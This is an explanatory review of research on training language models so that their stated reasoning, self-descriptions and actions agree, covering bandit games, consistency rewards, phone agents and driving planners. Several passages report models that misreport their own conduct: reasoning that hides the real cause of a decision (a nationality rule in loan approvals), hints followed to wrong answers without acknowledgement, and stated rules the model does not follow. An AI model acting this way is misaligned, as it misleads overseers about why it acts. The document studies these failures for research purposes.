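# Training methods that bring language models' statements and actions into agreement

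## What it means for a model's words and actions to disagree

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word (a *token*). Most of that text only informs readers, but people now connect models to booking systems, code repositories and vehicle fleets, where other software carries out part of what the model writes. A model can therefore say one thing and do another, and researchers have developed several training methods that reduce the mismatch.

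A model that plans routes for a haulage firm might say that an old bridge is unsafe for trucks and then route a truck over it. The warning is a *statement*, which means anything a model says about the world, its reasons or its own conduct. The route is an *action*, which means the output that takes effect. In other settings, an action may be a move in a game, a command to a piece of software, a refusal or a delivered answer. A statement and an action *agree* when the model takes the action that the statement predicts or recommends, even if the statement is false or the action is a mistake.

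### Where the warning appears

What the truck on the bridge reveals about the model depends on where the model gave its warning.

A model might write that a bridge has a ten-tonne limit, that the truck weighs eighteen tonnes and that the ring road is the better choice, and then order the truck across the bridge. Reasoning text that a model writes before its action, in the same output, is called a *rationale*. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's action differs from the one its rationale supports. They gave Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized Google model, a game with several buttons that pay out at different, unknown rates. At each step the model had to compute a standard score for every button, consisting of its average payout plus a bonus that is larger for less-explored buttons, and then press the button with the highest score. The rationale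 identified the right button in 87% of cases. When the rationale was correct, the model pressed the right button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The share of cases in which a model works out the right action but takes another is called the *knowing-doing gap*. These figures come from one small experiment on a 2024 model, so they are weak evidence of how wide the gap is in current systems.

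The model may instead give the warning after it has given the route. Someone pastes the route into a new query and asks whether it is safe for a truck, and the model says no. Here the disagreement is between an answer the model produced and its judgment of that answer. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) opens with an example from September 2023 in which ChatGPT correctly gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, then called "7+8=15" false. The paper names this missing property *generator-validator consistency*, meaning that a model's judgment of an answer matches the answer it produces when asked directly. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, was consistent in 76% of the paper's test cases. The inconsistency alone is not enough to tell whether the answer or the judgment is wrong. ChatGPT added correctly and then misjudged the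 result, but a model can also produce a bad route and then judge it correctly.

The model's statement and action may also occur in separate conversations. When a manager asks how it deals with weak bridges, the model says it never sends trucks over them, but it sends one over a weak bridge the next day. A *self-description* is a general account that a model gives of its behavior in a separate context from that behavior. In an example from *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, described itself as unwilling to respond to requests that invoke stereotypes or discrimination. But it complied when a user asked it to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers.

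These pairings differ in the text available to the model as it writes. A route follows its rationale in the same text, so the rationale can influence it directly. When the model writes a judgment, the answer under review is in its context. A self-description and the conduct it describes share no text, so they can match only because of what the model carries between conversations, chiefly its parameters. Agreement in this last pairing is therefore the least likely to happen by accident, and the most interesting when it does occur.

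### Three ways to remove the disagreement

The haulage firm could train the model to make its warning and its route match in three ways. It could change the statement, so that the model calls the bridge safe and keeps sending trucks over it. It could change the action, so that the model still warns about the bridge but sends trucks by the ring road. Or it could change both, so that the model says the bridge can bear anything under ten tonnes and sends only trucks below that weight across.

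Changing the model's statement, its action, or both can make its statements predict its routes, but the trucks' safety depends on the bridge. If the bridge is weak, changing only the statement leaves the trucks in danger and removes the only warning. If the bridge is sound and the model confused it with another one, changing only the action sends the trucks on a needless detour for a false reason. Changing both is no safer, since the ten-tonne limit may be made up.

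*Self-CTRL* gives an example in which training either a model's actions or its statements brought the two into agreement. A user asks the model to read applicants' personal statements for "cultural fit" and point out minority candidates who might struggle with a university's traditional values. Before training, the model's stated rule excluded discriminatory content, yet the model offered to do the analysis. Pres and colleagues had eight AI judges, each instructed in a different ethical framework, vote on whether the response complied with the rule, and none voted yes. After training on actions, the model refused the request and all eight voted yes. After training on statements, the model's rule had shrunk to such things as instructions for suicide and recipes for explosives. All eight judges again voted yes, although the model was still willing to do the discriminatory analysis.

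The version with both sides in training also refused and won every vote, although the part of its new rule quoted in the paper concerns graphic violence, not discrimination. A reader would be unlikely to predict the refusal from that text. The judges were checking compliance, and a refusal complies with almost any list of prohibitions. A model can therefore score well without full agreement, which requires its statement to predict its action.

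*Degenerate solutions* are extreme cases in which a model scores perfect agreement but an observer learns nothing from it. A route planner never contradicts itself if it promises to refuse every delivery and does so, or if its only stated rule is as vague as "drive carefully". A model that approves every answer will also approve its own, so Li and colleagues sometimes asked the model for a deliberately wrong answer and checked that it rejected it.

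### The training tools

All the methods in this field use a small set of standard tools to adjust a model's *parameters*, the billions of numbers that determine how probable each output is after a given prompt.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to imitate good outputs. A trainer collects prompts paired with such outputs and adjusts the model's parameters to make those outputs more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the calculation is the same as in the model's original training on web text, except that the model learns to predict only the responses and not the prompts. To teach routing this way, the haulage firm would supply thousands of routes written by experienced dispatchers, and the model would learn to write similar ones. It would not try its own routes during training, so it could not learn from the ones that failed.

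In *reinforcement learning* the model does try. It produces an output, and a program, a person or another model assigns that output a number, the *reward*. The usual way to turn rewards into changes of the parameters is the *policy gradient* ("policy" being the field's word for whatever chooses the actions, here the model itself):

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

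Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the model's output, θ is the model's parameters and Δθ is the change to them. The term π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to *y* after *x*, and the gradient ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x) is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise that probability. The *advantage* *A* measures how much better the output did than expected. The update makes the output more probable if *A* is positive and less probable if it is negative, with a step proportional to the size of *A*.

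The formula doesn't account for why an output did well. In many set-ups, *y* is the whole text, including both the rationale and the route, and every token in it receives the same advantage. Suppose the rationale contains a warning against the bridge, but the route crosses it anyway and the truck arrives early. If the reward depends only on the arrival time, the update makes both the warning and the crossing more probable.

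Calculating the advantage requires an estimate of the expected reward. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to make this estimate. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, instead samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose the planner proposes four routes, and one earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the successful route an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all four routes earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

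Training a model to maximize reward can move it far from the original and make it lose abilities or fluency. Trainers often counter this with a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They keep a frozen copy of the original model and sample outputs from the model being trained. For each output, they take its log probability under the new model and subtract its log probability under the copy. They average these differences, multiply the average by a constant β, and subtract the result from the reward. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original. Lambert notes that many recent recipes for training reasoning models omit the penalty. It is particularly useful in training for agreement, though, because it can limit changes to a model's statements while its actions are trained, or the reverse. *Self-CTRL* used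 a related penalty in this way, limiting changes to the stated rules while training the responses, and vice versa.

Models trained by imitation and by reinforcement can also differ in how well they generalize. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which models learned to navigate city streets using compass directions and then had to use left and right. In the text-only version, reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. Likewise, a model that has learned to match its words to its routes on a hundred training bridges may fail to do so on a new bridge, or on ferries. Showing that the model generalizes requires a *held-out test*, which uses kinds of statement or action that the training never paired or rewarded.

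### Why separate examples leave room for disagreement

In their ordinary form, these tools don't compare the warning with the route. Supervised fine-tuning adds up a score over separate pairs of prompt and output, and reinforcement learning adds up rewards over separate prompts. The haulage firm's training data might contain an engineer's answer that the bridge is unsafe for trucks, along with dispatchers' routes from before the bridge cracked, many of which cross it. A model that reproduces both fully meets the training objective, because no part of the total score falls when the two conflict.

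GRPO compares only the rewards of several answers to the same prompt, not what the model says under one prompt with what it does under another. A grader could easily check a rationale against the action, since both are in the same output, but a reward that depends only on the result does not include that check.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, attribute a wide range of failures to scoring outputs one at a time. They propose a function that takes two or more prompts together with the model's outputs and returns a higher value when the outputs are consistent, for example 0 for a consistent pair and −1 for a contradiction. A training target built on such a function is a *self-consistency objective*. The corresponding reward in reinforcement learning is a *consistency reward*, which is given when two outputs agree, separately from any reward for correctness.

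They concede that agreement can also emerge without any of this if the data are regular enough, the model is expressive enough and the examples are broad enough. They reply that developers have nearly exhausted the easily available text and the inconsistencies remain. This shows that ordinary training has not been sufficient so far, but not that it cannot be. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide some more direct support in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*. They trained older models on words alone or on deeds alone and found that whichever was left untrained changed to match only poorly and unpredictably.

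A consistency function still requires someone to specify which outputs should match and how, so one could object that it only moves the difficulty. Pres and colleagues respond that recognizing a conflict is much easier than writing the right output from scratch. In the bridge example, anyone can see without an engineer's help that "unsafe for trucks" conflicts with a truck route across the bridge. The check is easy because it compares only the two outputs and doesn't examine the bridge, so agreement between them doesn't guarantee that they are true.

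An animal's actions are the main evidence of what it believes. A language model also makes statements, and training can change both its statements and its actions. If training makes the two agree, it is an open question whether their agreement strengthens the case that the model has beliefs or removes the evidence that would have tested whether it does.

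## Reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning, rewarded by results

The simplest way to train for agreement is to let a model write a rationale, carry out the action at the end of it and reward the result. This doesn't reward agreement directly, but a model that works out the best action and then takes a worse one loses reward, so the training might close the knowing-doing gap as a side effect. Schmied and colleagues tried this on Google's Gemma2 models, mainly in the button game they had used to measure the gap.

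### The button game

Researchers call the game a *multi-armed bandit*, after the slot machine. Each button's payouts vary randomly around its average, and the player has 50 presses to collect as much as possible. The player can collect money now by pressing the button that has paid best so far, or risk wasting a press on a new one that may pay better.

The score that Gemma2 had to compute comes from the *upper-confidence-bound* rule (UCB), which handles this trade-off. For button *a* at step *t*, the score is:

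$$\text{score}_t(a) = \bar{r}_t(a) + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(a)}}$$

The first term is the average payout and the second is the exploration bonus. *N* is the number of times the player has pressed the button, and the constant α sets how much exploration counts. An untried button has an *N* of zero and an infinite bonus, so a player following the rule tries every button once before relying on the scores.

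Schmied and colleagues illustrate this with a program that plays a five-button game by following the rule, with the bonus simplified to √(1/*N*). At step 4, the game stands as follows.

| Button | Presses | Average payout | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | −1.91 | −0.91 |
| Green | 1 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| Red | 1 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| Yellow | 0 | none yet | untried |
| Orange | 0 | none yet | untried |

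Green has the best computed score after one good payout, but the program presses yellow because it hasn't tried yellow yet. A greedy player would press green again, though one payout is poor evidence. By step 11, green's average has dropped to 0.54 after four presses, and red leads with a score of 1.71 to green's 1.04.

### How wide the gap was

Gemma2 27B played 64 games of 50 steps each, writing out the UCB rule and its scores before every press. A rationale counted as correct if it gave the top score to the right button, even if the arithmetic was slightly off. An action counted as optimal if it pressed the button with the highest score, and as greedy if it instead pressed the best of the buttons already tried. The table gives each combination of rationale and action as a share of all decisions.

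| Rationale | Greedy action | Optimal action | Other action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% | 90.3% |
| Incorrect | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The paper gives the rate of greedy actions after a correct rationale as 58% in one place and 64% in another. The 58% is a share of all decisions, and dividing it by the 90.3% of decisions that had a correct rationale gives 64%. By the same division, the model pressed the right button after 24% of its correct rationales, slightly more than the 21% in the paper's text. The total for correct rationales is also inconsistent. It is about 90% when the top row is added up, 87% in the main text and 89% in an appendix. These differences are small compared with the main result, which is that in 69% of all decisions the model worked out the right button but pressed another.

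In most of those decisions, Gemma2 27B mistakenly pressed the best button it had tried so far instead of a new one. A greedy press can be wrong under this definition only while some button is still untried, because once a player has tried every button, the best tried button is the best overall. The researchers tried stronger wording, explicit instructions to put untried buttons first, and a hint that an infinite score beats any other, but the results stayed much the same.

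The mistake may not always lie between the model's words and its action. In the one response that Schmied and colleagues print, the model gives blue a score of 1.17, green a score of 1.47 and the other buttons a score of infinity. It then writes that green has the highest score, and presses green. The press matches the model's conclusion, but the conclusion contradicts its scores, and the test still counts this as a gap between knowing and doing. They don't report how many of their cases are like this. If most are, the gap is largely a reasoning error, and training could remove it without making the model any more likely to do what it concludes.

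The table also doesn't show how much the mistake reduces the payout. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a test built on long simulated business tasks, addresses this by comparing the model with a reference player that sees the same observations and draws the best possible inferences from them. Researchers can then separate losses due to misreading the situation from losses due to reading it correctly and failing to act.

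### Training on the payouts

In the fine-tuning experiments, the model receives the instructions and a history of recent presses and payouts. It writes a rationale and an action as one text of up to 256 tokens. A program extracts the last action in the text, presses that button and returns the payout. If it finds no valid action, it presses a random button and subtracts 5 from the reward. The researchers rescale the payouts so that this penalty doesn't dominate training.

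Each text gets credit for the payouts from its own step to the end of the game. Subtracting an estimate of the expected total gives the advantage *A*. GRPO would have required several alternative continuations from every step of every game, which was too expensive, so the researchers used PPO's *clipped objective*:

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

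The ratio ρ is the probability of the text under the current parameters divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Once training has made a successful text 20% more probable, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. This limit keeps a few lucky rewards from changing the model too much. The last term is the KL penalty, with β set to 0.05.

The probabilities in ρ cover the rationale and the action together, so a lucky press still reinforces a rationale that argued against it.

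The researchers trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma2 for 30,000 updates on 512 games and tested them on new ones.

### What the training changed

The standard measure of play is *cumulative regret*, the total payout a player loses by not always pressing the best button. Training lowered it for the 2B model. The paper is inconsistent about the 9B model. The main text reports an improvement, but an appendix reports that the untrained model did better than the trained one in the main comparison. The researchers suggest that training made the model explore more, and that 50 presses may be too few for the extra exploration to reduce regret.

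Training did make the 2B model explore more. With ten buttons, the untrained model tried about 40% of them in a game, and training raised this by 12 percentage points. The model also tended to copy whichever button appeared most often in its history, even a bad one. When the history repeated a button up to ten times, training reduced the share of copied presses from 70% to 35%, but with many more repetitions, the tendency largely remained.

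The 2B model also improved at tic-tac-toe, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Its average score against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, it rose from −0.95, which means losing nearly every game, to 0. The model was given a list of legal moves in these games, and without it the trained model averaged only 0.45 against the random opponent.

Rewarding exploration directly worked better than relying on payouts alone. With a bonus of 1 for each press of a new button, the 2B model tried 70% of the buttons instead of 50%, and its regret fell further. Making models try every button at the start of a game also brought large gains, even without training. The models could choose well among the buttons they had tried, but they tried too few on their own.

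Rationales helped the small model learn from payouts, since a version trained without them barely matched an untrained model that wrote them. But when the researchers trained models to imitate the UCB program, models that copied only its presses did about as well as models that also copied its calculations, and both came close to the program itself. A model can therefore learn to play this game well without stating any reasons, so better play doesn't by itself show that its statements and actions agree more.

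### Whether the gap narrowed

The paper's abstract claims that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap. Repeating the table after training would test this, but the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, has no second table in its main text or appendices. The researchers measured the gap only on the 27B model, because the smaller ones struggled to compute the scores, while the successful bandit training was on the smaller models. They also tried LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added parameters, on the 9B and 27B models, but it didn't improve the models' decisions enough. The paper's conclusion lists less greediness, less copying and better performance as the benefits of training, but not a narrower gap.

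The rise in exploration is indirect evidence for the claim. The 27B model's gap came mostly from not pressing new buttons, and the 2B model pressed more new buttons after training. But the 2B model's rationales may also have changed. If they favored familiar buttons before training and new ones after, the model was already acting on its reasoning before training, and training improved the reasoning.

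In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a three-button version of the bandit test to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, before and after training it to answer questions about scientific papers. The training began with imitation, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and also graded the plan behind them. When their rationales were correct, the original model pressed the right button 41.6% of the time and the trained model 50.3%. The training did not involve bandits, so the increase is a small sign that the habit of acting on one's reasoning can carry over to a new task.

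The evidence is weak, though. The rationales were correct on only 13.7% of steps before training and 16.5% after. Guessing among the three buttons would do better, so the models probably often failed to produce usable scores. Training increased the share of steps on which both the rationale and the press were correct, but the share with a correct rationale and a wrong press hardly changed (8.0% before, 8.2% after).

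Training can also improve the actions an agent would choose without reasoning. *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) compares the actions agents choose after reasoning with those they choose from the prompt alone. Under ordinary training, the difference between the two changed little, which suggests that the agents' immediate choices improved along with their reasoned ones. Training less directly on the actions generally widened the difference in two simulated text environments, so reasoning could change the agents' actions more, but the effect was mixed on a third test.

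### Agreement without the real reason

Even when a model does what its rationale recommends, the rationale may not mention what produced the decision. A rationale that does is *faithful*. In *Do Models Say What They Learn?*, Arditi and colleagues (2025) set up a case where they knew the cause in advance. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write out its reasoning and then approve or reject a loan application that listed the applicant's age, gender, education, job, nationality, income and expenses. They rewarded approval for every Canadian and rejection for every American.

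After about 150 training steps, the model's decisions matched nationality in 99.5% of new applications, but it never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, usually in a recap of the applicant's details. In one pair of applications, the researchers changed only the nationality of a 65-year-old administrator whose expenses were $1,090 a year higher than his income. The model approved the Canadian's loan, calling the deficit too small to be a major concern, but rejected the American's because of a high risk of default.

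In both cases the statement and the action agree, since a reader of either rationale would predict the decision. The decision also seems to follow from the rationale, since about 85% of decisions stayed the same when the researchers kept the reasoning fixed and switched the nationality in the application. Commenters on the study pointed out that this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rationale that ends by calling the applicant likely to repay has almost stated the decision already. When Arditi deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model write a new ending, only about 37% of decisions stayed the same, because the nationality in the application was still influencing the reasoning as the model wrote it.

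A plausible explanation is that the policy gradient can reinforce only text that the model produces. If the model never cites nationality as a reason, it is never rewarded for doing so. The study's results for other hidden rules fit this account. After training, the model cited the relevant attribute somewhat more often if citing it had tended to accompany correct decisions beforehand, and somewhat less often if it had tended to accompany wrong ones. Arditi and colleagues call the work preliminary, and their results for these other rules depend on another model's judgment of whether a rationale really used an attribute. The task is also so easy that the model had little need to reason.

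Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a similar limit with harder tasks in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They slipped hints into test questions and checked whether a Claude model that used a hint mentioned doing so in its reasoning. Reinforcement learning that rewarded results on mathematics and coding problems at first made such mentions more common. The rate then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, they rewarded the model for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow the hints almost every time but seldom mentioned them.

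If training can reinforce only what a model already says, one remedy is to fine-tune the model, before reinforcement learning begins, to acknowledge when a cue in the prompt has influenced it. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

### When the answer needs the reasoning

The loan task may be a special case, because a model can solve it from the nationality alone. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on a wider range of problems, covering 40 kinds of puzzle. They rewarded the model based only on its answers and measured its reasoning before and after training.

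Their main measure, *causal importance of reasoning* (CIR), captures how much the answer depends on the reasoning. The researchers cut a rationale of *T* tokens off after each token *k* and force the model to answer at once. They record the probability *p<sub>k</sub>* that it gives its eventual answer, and compare it with the probability *p<sub>T</sub>* after the full rationale:

$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

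JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A CIR near zero means the model was about as likely to give its answer at the start of the rationale as at the end. A second measure, *sufficiency of reasoning*, tests whether the rationale is clear enough to understand on its own. Another model reads the rationale with the answer removed, once with the question and once without it. The rationale passes if that model reaches the same answer both times.

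Training lowered CIR on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained the model again, this time to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, it was about as accurate as the model that reasoned. On tasks where at least one had ended up high, the model that reasoned was 18 points more accurate. Rewarding results seems to make answers depend more on the reasoning when the model needs it to get the answer, and often makes them depend on it less when it doesn't.

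Models trained on harder problems do look better. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, needed between 74% and 88% of its individual reasoning steps to reach its answers on five of six tasks. Most general-purpose models in the comparison needed almost none of theirs. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that three reasoning models described the influence of a cue in the prompt much more reliably than ordinary chat models did. In *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint had influenced their answers, twelve reasoning models acknowledged it 70% of the time on average, though the rate ranged from 40% to 90% by model.

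These studies compare finished models that differ in much more than their rewards, so they can't show that rewarding results produced the advantage. Chua and Evans suggest instead that ordinary chat models may be less faithful because their training relies on reward models, which score whole responses for how much people would like them. The few studies that compare models before and after training are less encouraging. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that faithfulness often fell during training in models that handle images. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a reward for accuracy alone left faithfulness roughly unchanged. Three runs with the same reward also differed more from one another than runs with different rewards did, so a change seen in a single run may be due to chance.

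*Why2Speak* also raises a problem for measures like CIR. Disturbing a rationale can change a model's answer just because the model relies on having reasoning text in that position, whatever the text says. This may account for part of a high CIR. The low scores in Yu and colleagues' study are harder to dismiss, because the model gave nearly the same answer however much of its reasoning they removed.

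Yu and colleagues found that a few good examples can prevent the decline. On eight tasks where CIR and sufficiency were close to zero, they first fine-tuned the model on step-by-step explanations by o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, leaving out the final answers, and then trained it on results as before. Without the explanations, CIR ended near 0.05 and accuracy near 30%. With 64 of them, CIR reached about 0.4, and the larger sets of examples also raised accuracy to between 50% and 63%. The fine-tuning gave the model reasoning worth relying on, and rewarding results then made the model rely on it more. But neither CIR nor sufficiency would have revealed the omission in the loan model's rationales, which could influence its decisions and read clearly without mentioning the applicant's nationality.

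## Rewards for acting as the reasoning says

Rewarding results doesn't reliably make a model act on its rationales, so several research groups have added a consistency reward for doing so. In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) first tested training without this reward. They used multiple-choice questions to compare two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small Alibaba model that accepts images and video. One was fine-tuned on worked solutions, and the other was that same version after GRPO training that rewarded correct answers.

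For one of the two measures, a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, checks whether each rationale is consistent with its answer. GRPO lowered the share of consistent responses from 85.2% to 81.3% on MathVista, a test of mathematics problems with pictures, and from 82.3% to 79.7% on MMVU, a test of specialist video questions. Average accuracy rose from 56.8% to 58.3% on two mathematics tests and from 61.1% to 61.5% on three video tests, although it fell slightly on MMVU. Human experts who checked 50 responses per test also found a decline in consistency, but of only three responses on MathVista and two on MMVU.

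Rewarding answers alone could plausibly cause such mismatches, because GRPO gives the rationale and the answer the same advantage. For example, if a model correctly reasons that the van turns left in a video but then answers "bus", training makes the correct rationale less probable along with the wrong answer. Video-R1-7B, another model trained with GRPO, showed a milder form of the gap in the button game, giving a wrong answer after correct reasoning in 18.4% of its MMVU responses. It gave a correct answer after faulty reasoning in 2.5%.

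For the other measure, the researchers keep the rationale and the video fixed, shuffle the answer options and have the model answer again. GRPO improved agreement by this measure, raising the share of MMVU questions on which the model chose the same option both times from 31.4% to 49.8%. Huang and colleagues attribute the low scores to rationales that end with a letter, such as "the answer is (C)". After the shuffle, C stands for a different option, so a model that picks the letter given in its rationale fails the test. The evidence that GRPO lowers agreement therefore comes from the judged measure.

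### Answering twice from the same reasoning

Huang and colleagues base a reward on the shuffle and add it to the usual reward for a correct first answer in the right format.

| The two answers | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| Same option, correct | 1 |
| Different options, one correct | 0.9 |
| Same option, wrong | 0.3 |
| Different options, both wrong | 0 |

The 0.9 lets sound reasoning keep most of the extra reward when the model slips at the end, for example when the rationale picks the van and the model answers "bus" but chooses the van after the shuffle. But two different answers, one of them correct, also earn three times as much as agreement on a wrong answer. The scheme is therefore largely a second reward for correctness, and the study doesn't separate the effect of agreement from that of the additional check.

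Training with this reward raised judged consistency to 87.5% on MathVista and 82.8% on MMVU, slightly above the levels before reinforcement learning. The judge's verdicts were not part of the reward, so the increase is some evidence of a real change. The trained model chose the same option after the shuffle on 74.6% of MMVU questions, but on only 29.6% and 17.3% of questions in the other two video tests. Average accuracy was higher than with ordinary GRPO, by 2.2 points on video and 1.5 points in mathematics. In a separate comparison, training took only 24% more computing time, because the second pass produces just an answer.

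### Matching words to taps

Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, rewarded agreement between reasoning and action in an agent that operates a phone. At each step the agent receives a screenshot and an instruction, writes a short rationale, and then taps, swipes, types, presses a system button such as Back or Home, or ends the task. At some steps the researchers hide or alter part of the screen, or replace the instruction with one unrelated to the open app, and the right response is to back out.

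A set of rules searches the rationale for cues to the agent's intent, such as words for typing, tapping, scrolling or going back, and for details such as the text to type or the direction of a swipe. Comparing these cues with the action gives a score *s* between −1 for a contradiction and 1 for a match. The researchers convert it to a reward between 0 and 1:

$$R_{\text{cons}}=\frac{s+1}{2}$$

This reward makes up 15% of the total. The other 85% depends on how closely the action matches a reference action.

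If the agent writes that it will type the name of a playlist but then taps the screen, the score *s* is negative because the cue is for typing and the action is a tap. At the lowest score, −1, the consistency reward is 0. If the agent writes only that it should continue with the task, and then taps, there is nothing for the rules to check, so *s* is about 0. The consistency reward is then 0.5, which adds 0.075 to the total. A rationale that fully matched the tap would add 0.15.

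Ordinary GRPO without the consistency reward reduced contradictions only slightly, from 27.6% of steps before reinforcement learning to 26.7%. Adding the consistency reward reduced them to 16.3%. Success on traps rose from 76.8% to 78.3%, but success on ordinary steps fell from 66.1% to 64.4%. The pattern was similar with the researchers' own variant of GRPO, which can still learn when every output in a group receives the same reward. The researchers used the same rules to assign the reward and to count contradictions, so the drop mainly shows that the agent learned to satisfy those rules.

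Keyword matching can miss errors like one in the paper's example. An agent has to enter "1500" in a unit converter and correctly works out that it still needs two zeros, but it taps the wrong place on the keypad. The paper doesn't list the target of a tap among the details to check, so the rules could count the action as matching the reasoning. Only the reward for matching the reference action would then penalize the mistake. Hu and colleagues defend the rules as a way to discourage clear contradictions that takes little compute and doesn't need another model to interpret every rationale. They cite the fall in contradictions and a manual audit as evidence that this is enough.

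### A critic for driving

A driving model's reasoning is harder to check with keywords, because it has to fit the road as well as the action. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model whose reward has three parts: another model's grade of the reasoning against a reference, a check that the reasoning matches the action, and a score for the planned path. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues argue in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) that matching the action is necessary but not sufficient. For example, a model could say it should brake for a pedestrian who isn't there, and then brake.

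They first compared an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning on 200 driving scenes. An annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The car's sideways position improved most reliably where the reasoning had also improved. But it also improved in some scenes where both versions' reasoning was equally unfounded or the earlier reasoning was better, so reinforcement learning can improve the driving without improving the reasoning.

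The researchers then trained a critic, which they named Pinocchio, to check reasoning in stages. Their planner describes the scene, justifies what it will do, names a maneuver from a fixed list (such as "yield" or "turn left") and plots a path for the next six seconds. The critic estimates the probability that each of five links is consistent:

- the description with the camera image
- the justification with the scene
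- the maneuver with the justification
- the path with the maneuver
- the path with the justification

To train the critic, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled 40,000 examples, half of which had errors added deliberately. On 100 examples that four people also labeled, Gemini agreed with the majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. The critic, a much smaller model, reached a balanced accuracy of 87% on new examples.

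The planner's reward is the sum of the logarithms of the critic's five probabilities, a penalty for straying from a human driver's path, and a small reward for correct format. Because of the logarithms, one bad link outweighs several good ones. Five probabilities of 0.9 contribute about −0.5, but if one drops to 0.01, their contribution falls to about −5.0.

The researchers trained the model on American roads and tested it on about 20,000 German scenes, using Gemini to judge consistency. The path error is the average distance between the model's path and the human driver's.

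| Training | Path error | All five links consistent | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Reward for the path | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Grade against reference reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Reward including the critic | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Here, unlike in Huang and colleagues' study, rewarding results alone raised agreement considerably. The critic raised it further, though the path error was about 4% larger. But Gemini also supplied the critic's training labels, so part of the gain may come from the planner adjusting to Gemini's standards.

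The researchers also tested the planner on 66 scenes that Gemini had edited to add a hazard, such as a fallen cyclist or a fire. In one scene with an added cyclist, the planner trained only on its path wrote that it should slow down, but sped up. The planner trained with the critic braked. Its reasoning and path were consistent and appropriate in five of the 66 scenes (7.6%), compared with three (about 4.5%) for each of the other models. The paper describes this two-scene difference as a 1.6-fold improvement on the best existing model.

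### Checking the statement against the world

A phone agent that says the mug is in the cupboard and then opens the cupboard has acted consistently with its statement, even if the mug is somewhere else. *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReBel (short for "Reward Belief"), a method that checks such statements against what the agent observes next. In the paper, a "belief" is a list of claims the agent writes about its surroundings before its reasoning and action.

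In one of their examples, the agent has to put a clean mug in a coffee machine in ALFWorld, a household simulated in text. It finds mug 1 on countertop 2, records that location and tries to pick the mug up. The simulator replies that the agent has picked up the mug from countertop 2, which supports the claim. Had the countertop been empty, the claim would have failed the check. The reward at step *t* is the share of checkable claims that the next observation supports:

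$$r_t^{\text{cons}}=\frac{\sum_k m_{t,k}\,C_{t,k}}{\sum_k m_{t,k}}$$

Here *m* is 1 if the next observation can settle claim *k* and 0 if it can't, and *C* is 1 if the observation supports the claim. If the agent makes three claims and the observation confirms one, refutes another and can't settle the third, the reward is one half. ReBel stores the third claim, and if a later observation settles it, the result counts toward the reward for the step at which the agent made the claim.

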